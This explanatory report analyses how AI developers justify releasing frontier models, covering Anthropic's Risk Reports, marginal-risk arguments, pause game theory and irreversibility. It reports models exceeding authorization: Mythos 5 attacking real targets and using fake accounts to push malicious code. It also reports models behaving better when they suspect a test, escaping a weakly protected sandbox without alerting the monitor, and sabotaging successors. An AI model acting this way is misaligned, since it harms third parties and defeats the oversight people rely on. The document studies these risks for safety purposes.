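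Karnofsky doubts that a company would persuade anyone else by pausing. He expects a long period in which developers can't show that risks are low but nobody can yet convince the world that they are high, and he thinks a company that paused during that period would mostly seem to be crying wolf. Even if he is right, that isn't evidence that the company's own system is safe, so a company that wants to proceed still needs some other justification.

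### From required safeguards to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the matching level. The company found lists of specific controls too rigid for future systems. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, but does not specify how.

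The policy gives some idea of what the argument must cover, mainly by naming the people it has to account for. If a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of biological weapon, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams. If the model can replace the rare experts needed to design a new type, the argument also has to cover well-funded groups. If the model can automate AI research, the argument has to cover top-tier states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

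None of this sets a standard for how convincing the argument must be. Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like independent bodies to decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, and it would like countries to agree on common standards of evidence. Until such bodies exist, the company that writes the argument mostly decides whether it is strong enough. A list of controls may miss the real danger, but outsiders can at least check whether a company has followed it.

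The new policy also changed the kind of document Anthropic writes. Karnofsky contrasts a safety case, which is meant to show that a developer has met a standard, with a Risk Report, which describes the level of risk, whatever it is. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

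Removing the penalty should make it easier to report bad news, but it also means that bad news has no automatic effect. The company can still proceed after a Risk Report finds a high risk. Another way to relieve the pressure is to keep the penalty and have somebody outside the company make the judgment. Anthropic's policy only partly does this.

### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each way that its models could cause a catastrophe, the report covers the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other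 developers' models. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions.

An outside review is required only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own assessment of its reasoning, including any disagreements.

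The August 2026 report claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier models. If none of them had such a problem, a new model trained in a similar way probably doesn't either, although this inference is weaker for a model with very different abilities.

Anthropic also draws on deliberate attempts to train misaligned models. It argued in its February report that researchers find it difficult to produce models that are coherently or subtly misaligned, which makes such models less likely to arise by accident. But a full training run is far larger than most experiments, and might produce misalignment that the experimenters could not. Anthropic's knowledge of its training processes helps address this risk, because the company can look for rewards that would encourage deception.

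The alignment tests are the most direct evidence because they examine the model itself. But this is also the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on inferring from good behaviour in tests that the model will behave well everywhere else. Anthropic lists hidden abilities and unnoticed test awareness as limitations. They matter most for this inference, because a model with both could pass the tests whatever its real inclinations were.

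Anthropic raised its overall rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The change shows that the rating can respond to bad news. But the ratings have no numbers attached, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic's report was also a month out of date when it was published. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

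METR has reviewed several of these documents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and published METR's review alongside an internal one. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to some unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR agreed with the August report on automated research, but this gives little support to the claim about hidden misalignment, which depends on different evidence.

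### When a model suspects a test

Testers want to know how a model behaves when the consequences are real, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently, just as a driver may slow down near a speed camera. Newer models appear to consider very often whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

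A model that considers the possibility does not necessarily act on it, and the effect on the evidence depends on how often it does. Let M mean that a model is misaligned. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M after the model passes a test:

P(M|pass) = P(pass|M) × P(M) / [P(pass|M) × P(M) + P(pass|not M) × P(not M)]

With invented numbers, suppose that there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model is misaligned. A well-aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one that does not notice the test fails 90% of the time. If misaligned models never notice, a pass reduces the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 1.1%:

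(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.011

Now suppose that a misaligned model notices it is being tested 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 96.4%. A pass then reduces the probability of misalignment only to about 9.7%, so the test is almost worthless.

Repeating the test might add little evidence of safety, even if the model sometimes fails to notice that it is being tested. If a misaligned model had an independent 4% chance of not noticing each test, and misbehaved whenever it didn't notice, it would have less than a 3% chance of passing 100 tests. But the tests it failed to notice might offer little temptation to misbehave. A cautious model might also misbehave only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, in which case the developer would learn no more from a thousand tests than from one.

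There is some evidence that models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put models in an artificial setting with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one setting, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it guess.

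Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 with the internet switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

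Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of good inclinations, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is a simulation. Test awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

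### Can other evidence make up for this?

Developers can use interpretability methods to study a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, which can reveal a suspicion that the model never states. Anthropic used such methods on Mythos 5 and found signs that the model was aware of breaking the rules when it took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, which no behavioural test could have shown as directly.

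The same methods can measure test awareness. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated behavioural audit, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the Bayesian example, the size of that effect determines whether passing a test is evidence of safety. So far, interpretability has been better at showing that the tests have a problem than at correcting their results.

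Records of what models have done avoid part of the problem, because they can show behaviour that no tester planned. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of records containing a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Those records came mainly from tests, training and other internal work, so they provide less evidence about how models behave with customers.

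Even a perfect record can't show that the risk is zero. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. For example, a hypothetical million conversations without sabotage would put the rate below about 3 in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. If the monitors catch only half of all cases, the bound doubles. The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, but the model may not yet have had a real opportunity for catastrophic sabotage.

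Live monitoring can catch misbehaviour that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but should no longer be the main form of control, and recommends relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

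One such property is that models write down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. AISI asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts.

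The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. A developer can therefore use monitoring as fairly good evidence against long, elaborate sabotage, but not against a short action that looks like ordinary work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. This supports a safety case based on safeguards and limited abilities, but does not make up for the missing evidence about inclination. A developer whose model could do serious damage in a few inconspicuous steps would therefore have to restrict what the model can access.

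Outsiders could check more of this evidence if they had better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise during development or internal use. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. They could then examine the company's procedures as well as its models and check, for example, whether its monitors cover every place a model is running.

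## Is a plan acceptable because the alternatives are worse?

A developer that cannot show its risk is low can still argue that holding back would leave the world in more danger. This can justify a 2% chance of catastrophe, far above any limit aviation or nuclear regulators would accept. Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready.

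### The premises

Written out in full, the argument goes as follows:

1. Other developers will build dangerous AI systems whether or not this one does.
2. Their plans are riskier than this developer's plan.
3. The total risk is lower if this developer takes part than if it stays out.
4. A developer may take a step that lowers the total risk, even if the step's own risk would otherwise be too high.

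Therefore, this developer may proceed.

A developer that is safer than its rival can still raise the total risk. In the invented example of a developer with a 2% risk and a rival with a 5% risk, the total rises from 5% to 6.9% if both go ahead. To lower the total, the developer also has to reduce the risk from the rival. It might do this by going first and keeping the rival out, by setting an example that makes the rival more careful, or by producing research and defences that protect people from the rival's systems.

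Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "collective action problem", in which people acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company now argues that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society, and that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept that sentence in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, so the company still presents the argument as preparation for a later decision.

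Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that a company that behaves responsibly can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is anecdotal evidence that rivals copy what attracts staff, which may not be what most reduces the risk of catastrophe. Amodei also concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field.

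Some people would deny that taking part is acceptable even if it lowers the total risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is considering a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so he rejected the view that George obviously ought to accept. Karnofsky defends Anthropic's change of policy, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he accepts that a developer could have good reasons to pause alone that do not depend on the consequences.

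### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively low, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because if a law or agreement could restrain a rival, the rival's risk is avoidable and does not belong in the baseline. A developer that helped defeat such a law could hardly use the resulting danger to justify its own risks.

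If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of keeping its current models or building stronger ones, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A reader could use these disclosures to challenge the decision, but Anthropic does not specify how large a risk the comparison can justify.

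The approval rule is a stronger check. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, they receive it only after the decision. But Anthropic makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about what the policy means, so that officer could end up deciding whether the role is major, and therefore whether the board and the Trust must approve the report.

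METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed this argument, but on harsher terms. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a developer could continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, now thinks METR overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the danger. A company that cannot tell whether its risk is high will rarely be ready to make such an announcement.

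### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. In the terms below, from the July 2026 version of the policy, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
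| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

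Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the comparative argument is about. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a highly capable model. The first competitor publishes a convincing safety case and the second publishes nothing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence about the second competitor. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three scenarios, but does not commit to it.

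When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise lasts only as long as the lead does. A six-month lead gives Anthropic at most about six months to make the strong argument, even if the work takes two years. The rule makes sense if a competitor's arrival would make waiting pointless, but it means the required safety standard can fall when a less careful company catches up.

Karnofsky describes these promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a serious solution to a coordination problem. Anthropic can learn little about its competitors' safeguards, or about models that they are still training or using only internally. He therefore opposes a promise that Anthropic will pause unless it has evidence that competitors are being careful, since this could commit it to a pause that hurts the company and that nobody thinks would help. He thinks the promises could help prevent a race to the bottom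 if every relevant company took Anthropic's approach. For example, a company with strong evidence that its models are not misaligned could share it, which would give the others a reason to match it.

The definition of a highly capable model has also changed. In February, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold covered models that could replace the company's research staff. It also covered a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Because progress compounds, doubling its pace much more than doubles a year's gains. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, and a year at twice the pace brings about an 81-fold one. AI tools that only prevented a slowdown would not count.

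Zinner points out that when Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, it did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a highly capable model is imminent. Even if one is, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had the required evidence about its competitors.

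### The baseline sets the bar

Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI accept the highest risks. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that existing methods would almost certainly lead to everyone's death. He would accept a powerful system whose chance of killing more than a billion people was just under 50%, if it carried out a "pivotal" task, such as stopping anyone else from building a system that killed everyone. Another forum post sets the requirement at 50% confidence or more in a good outcome, which also allows a chance of disaster close to 50%.

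These thresholds make sense only if disaster is almost certain without the plan. In an invented example, two people agree that a plan carries a 49% risk, but one puts the risk without it at 99% and the other at 5%. By the first person's estimate, the plan roughly halves the risk, while by the second's it makes the risk almost ten times higher. If both accept any plan that lowers the total risk, the first will proceed and the second won't.

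Yudkowsky thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from certain death to any real chance of survival, and that reducing the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more effort. He did not consider a 49% risk comfortable. Someone can therefore set a very loose bar and still strongly oppose what developers are doing. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, was among those who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic in November 2026.

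Karnofsky looks for ways to reduce risk a little at a time. He rejects the idea of a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve on which better safety work barely improves the chance of success until that work is very good. If the curve is nearly flat where developers are now, a company that is somewhat more careful than its rivals may reduce the total risk by almost nothing. On Karnofsky's view, the same extra care could be well worth having.

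The choice of baseline matters just as much for a single company. Amodei compares the world with one in which Anthropic never existed, but the company can no longer choose that world. It can stop, continue or slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk would have been 8% if the company had never existed, and that it will be 6% if the company stops now, 5% if it continues at full speed and 4% if it slows down. Continuing is better than stopping or never having existed, but it is still the wrong choice because slowing down carries less risk. Anyone using the comparative argument has to compare a plan with the best available alternative.

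Amodei's case for proceeding is only partly comparative. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, both because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and because of AI's benefits. But he also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This condition is absolute, since it would apply even if Anthropic's rivals were worse. To know when it was no longer met, outsiders would need a figure, or at least a description of the evidence that would change his mind.

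### What if the rival responds?

The comparative argument treats what rivals do as fixed. In the example with a 2% risk for the developer and 5% for the rival, suppose that the developer can keep the rival out by going first. If it pauses and the rival takes no notice, the risk rises to 5%. But perhaps the rival would pause too, and both could use the time to reduce the total risk to 0.5%. Let q be the probability that the rival follows. The risk if the developer pauses is:

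0.5% × q + 5% × (1 − q) = 5% − 4.5% × q

Pausing is better when this is below 2%, which requires q, the chance that the rival follows, to be more than two thirds. By this reasoning, a developer should go ahead if it thinks the chance is 30% and pause if it thinks the chance is 80%.

Pausing is the better choice at a lower q if going first might not keep the rival out. With a 60% chance of keeping the rival out, going first has a total risk of about 4%, and pausing is better if q is more than about 23%. If the chance of keeping the rival out is below about 39%, pausing is better even if the rival is certain to ignore the pause. People who disagree about pausing may therefore be disagreeing about how likely a lead is to keep a rival out.

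Karnofsky expects that few rivals would follow if Anthropic paused on its own in the political environment of early 2026. He thinks the pause would embolden other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose ending the race, so a company may be more persuasive if it stays ahead.

This is a good reason to make a conditional offer, in which the developer agrees to stop only if its rival does. If the rival refuses, the developer goes first as planned, with a risk of 2%. If the rival accepts, the risk falls to 0.5%. Even a 30% chance of acceptance reduces the expected risk to 1.55%. Making the offer is better than going ahead without one, as long as it takes no time and the developer can check that the rival has stopped. When a conditional offer is possible, the developer should therefore compare going ahead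 with making the offer, rather than with pausing alone.

A short delay is another alternative. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. To use invented numbers again, if a delay cut the developer's risk from 2% to 1%, it would be worthwhile as long as the rival had less than a 25% chance of using the time to get there first. Six weeks is unlikely to decide a race when the leader is several months ahead, but it could if two companies are level.

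In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. The six-week delay shows that a developer can hold back a finished model without waiting for its rivals to agree, but it is too short to clearly prove him wrong. Eadicicco also describes it as a pause in general release, so it may not have slowed the company's research.

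### When every developer makes the argument

Suppose that five developers each add an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Each company can correctly say that the other four already impose a risk of about 3.9%, and that its own system adds only about one percentage point. If one point seems small enough, all five proceed. The total risk is then 4.9%, which none of them chose, and a company that would have refused to impose that much risk alone has helped create it.

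A limit on each company's absolute risk would not solve this problem if the limit were also 1%. The developers would have to divide a limit on their total risk between them. If that total limit were 1%, five equally risky developers would each have to stay below about 0.2%. No company can enforce this division on the others, which is why Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations and wants third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

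The companies' influence on one another could change the result. Suppose that four developers each have a 1.5% risk, for a total of 5.9%, and a more careful fifth considers joining with a risk of 1%. If its example persuades the others to reduce their risk to 1% each, the total falls to 4.9%. If its entry makes them race harder and their risk rises to 2% each, the total rises to 8.7%. The total stays at 5.9% if the others' risk falls to about 1.25% each. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that a developer can influence others for the better, but joining reduces the total risk only if that influence outweighs the extra pressure to race.

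Five developers also cannot all be right that their own plan is the safest. Each knows its own precautions in detail and sees mainly the failures of the others, so all five could sincerely make the same mistake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler is reporting other people's opinions, which do not measure the risk, but they show that Anthropic's claim to be the safest developer needs support from someone outside the company.

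### The statement against Anthropic

The most prominent attack on Anthropic's position came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

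According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. Its signatories included AI safety researchers and critics who wanted development to slow down, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They could hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) focuses on the gap between Anthropic's image and what the center calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

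Someone who accepts the comparative argument could reply that a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. The signatories write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they do not claim that the world would be less dangerous without Anthropic, so their statement does little to show how much Anthropic changes the overall risk.

It works better as an objection to letting a company judge its own case. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A developer that expects to make a lot of money by staying ahead has a strong incentive to believe that staying ahead makes everyone safer. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills. If the accusation is true and any of those bills would have restrained Anthropic's rivals, Anthropic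 could not fairly treat all the risk from those rivals as unavoidable when judging its own marginal risk.

Anthropic's public defence has been more general. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Twelve days later, Amodei denied that this meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. These examples are some evidence against the charge that safety is only branding, but weaker evidence against the charge about racing, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up the race by remaining at the front.

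### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, but both would rather pause together than race together. An enforceable agreement to pause would therefore benefit both. Critics worried that by dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had announced that it would be the first to break any informal agreement to do so.

Karnofsky denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This alone does not show that he is right, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a rival that paused alone. But such a company would rather everyone paused than everyone raced. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that a pause would leave it permanently in second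 place, might prefer that everyone race.

Someone would have to persuade such a company that the danger was real, or a government would have to restrain it, because offering it a reliable agreement would not be enough. Karnofsky therefore does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which refers to a collective action problem. Both descriptions can be true if developers need rules that apply to all of them but some would never accept them voluntarily.

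His claim is about particular companies at a particular time, and he accepts that it could change. He also says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. A developer that takes this position has to keep checking whether its rivals have become more willing to cooperate.

### Changing the alternatives

Some developers have asked for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If the leading companies all kept to such limits, none could justify exceeding them by citing what the others were doing.

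A shared limit needs a measure that every company can apply to its models. Two models would be easier to compare by a single score than by their safety cases, but a company might find ways to make its models more dangerous without changing the score.

In the two-developer example, a joint pause was attractive because it reduced the risk to 0.5%. If a faulty measure let both companies keep advancing, and the joint risk was 2%, the agreement would be no better than letting the safer developer go first and keep the rival out. It could still be worth having if neither company could keep the other out, because the risk without it would then be 6.9%.

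Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary action. His essay proposes rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and the overall pace of frontier AI, as well as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. If its competitors did the same, each company would have better evidence about the others' safeguards, and it would be easier to tell when Anthropic's promises to delay applied.

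When OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for common rules, it is harder for either to claim that the other's conduct can't be changed. A developer that wants to justify its next step by comparing it with the alternatives now has to include a negotiated limit among them, and explain what it did to bring one about. Asking for rules does not show that the two companies would slow down together, and the less cautious companies that worried Karnofsky might still refuse.

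## How much does it matter whether a step can be undone?

A developer can compare its plan with every alternative and still choose badly, because it is partly guessing about its own system and its rivals. A mistake matters less if the developer can undo it. In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wilderness worked out how the ability to undo a choice should affect the decision.

### Why waiting can be better than a good bet

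Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. For example, a government that is considering flooding a valley to build a dam can wait a year and still build it, but once it floods the valley, it cannot undo the loss if it later learns how valuable the valley was. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits ignores this difference, so it can favour building when waiting would be better. The economist Claude Henry described the same effect in 1974. Even someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome should allow for it.

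The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what someone learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting brings new information.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer's plan has a 90% chance of being sound, which would bring a gain of 10. Otherwise it fails irreversibly, with a loss of 60. Proceeding now is worth:

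0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If the choice were between now and never, the developer should proceed. But suppose that it can wait, at a cost of 1, for a test that shows for certain whether the plan is sound. It would then abandon an unsound plan, and waiting is worth:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

Waiting is better by 5, even though proceeding has a positive expected value. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) describes two ways economists measure this advantage. One is the net value of waiting, which is 5 here. The other, from Arrow and Fisher, is the value of learning for someone who waits. That is 6, because waiting is worth 8 with learning and only 2 without it.

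If the developer could reverse a failure at a loss of 5, proceeding now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. The developer should then proceed without the test, because testing would mean a loss of 1 and prevent an average loss of only 0.5. Even a perfect test is worth waiting for only if a failure would mean a loss of more than 10.

### How good the test has to be

No real test is perfect. Suppose that the test approves every sound plan but catches only a fraction d of unsound ones. In the irreversible case, waiting pays if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

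0.1 × d × 60 > 1

The test therefore has to catch more than one sixth of unsound plans, a low threshold because the loss is so large. False alarms raise the threshold. If the test also rejected 10% of sound plans, the developer would lose another 0.9 on average, and the test would have to catch about 32% of unsound plans.

Tests of alignment may not meet even the lower bar. In the earlier example, where misaligned models notice tests 96% of the time, the test catches only 3.6% of them, so it is not worth waiting for. Information can also arrive too late, as it did with Anthropic's laboratory trial. A developer that defends a delay by appealing to option value should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

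Some information comes only from using the system. A small, reversible step, such as a trial with a few hundred customers, may then be better than either waiting or committing fully.

### Which AI decisions can be undone?

How far a developer can undo a step depends on who holds the model and what the model has already done. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI's controls change from one stage to the next, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without an internet connection. Internal use gives the model access to the company's messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in the danger.

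The table sorts some common steps roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Step | What the developer can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training in isolation | Stop the run and delete the model | Effects outside, if the model got out |
| Internal use | Switch the model off and remove its access | Code it changed, data it sent elsewhere, successors it helped to train |
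| Release on the developer's own servers | Withdraw the model | Harm that users have already done, and rival models trained on its answers |
| Publication of weights | Stop distributing new copies | Every copy that someone else has downloaded |
| Undetected sabotage of a successor's training | Nothing, until someone discovers it | Hidden behaviour in the successor, and perhaps in the models it helps to build |

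A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but this does not undo harm that has already occurred, such as a user spreading a pathogen with the model's help. Developers should therefore ask how quickly the harm could occur, as well as how quickly they could withdraw the model.

Sabotage is last in the table because people can reverse it only if they know about it. Anthropic's policy refers to "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". If staff learn that a model has altered its successor's training, they can discard the successor and train another. If they don't find out, the successor may help train the next model and assess its safety. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI analyze them for signs of trouble. Good logs would make more sabotage reversible, as long as the models under suspicion cannot tamper with the logs or the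 analysis.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing weights is the clearest example of an irreversible release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced a new model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* in October 2026. It offered the model on its own services immediately and promised the full weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

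A company that hosts a model can respond to misuse by filtering requests and banning users. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Moonshot therefore had to limit the model's abilities before publishing the weights. Someone with enough data and computing power might still train the missing skills back in.

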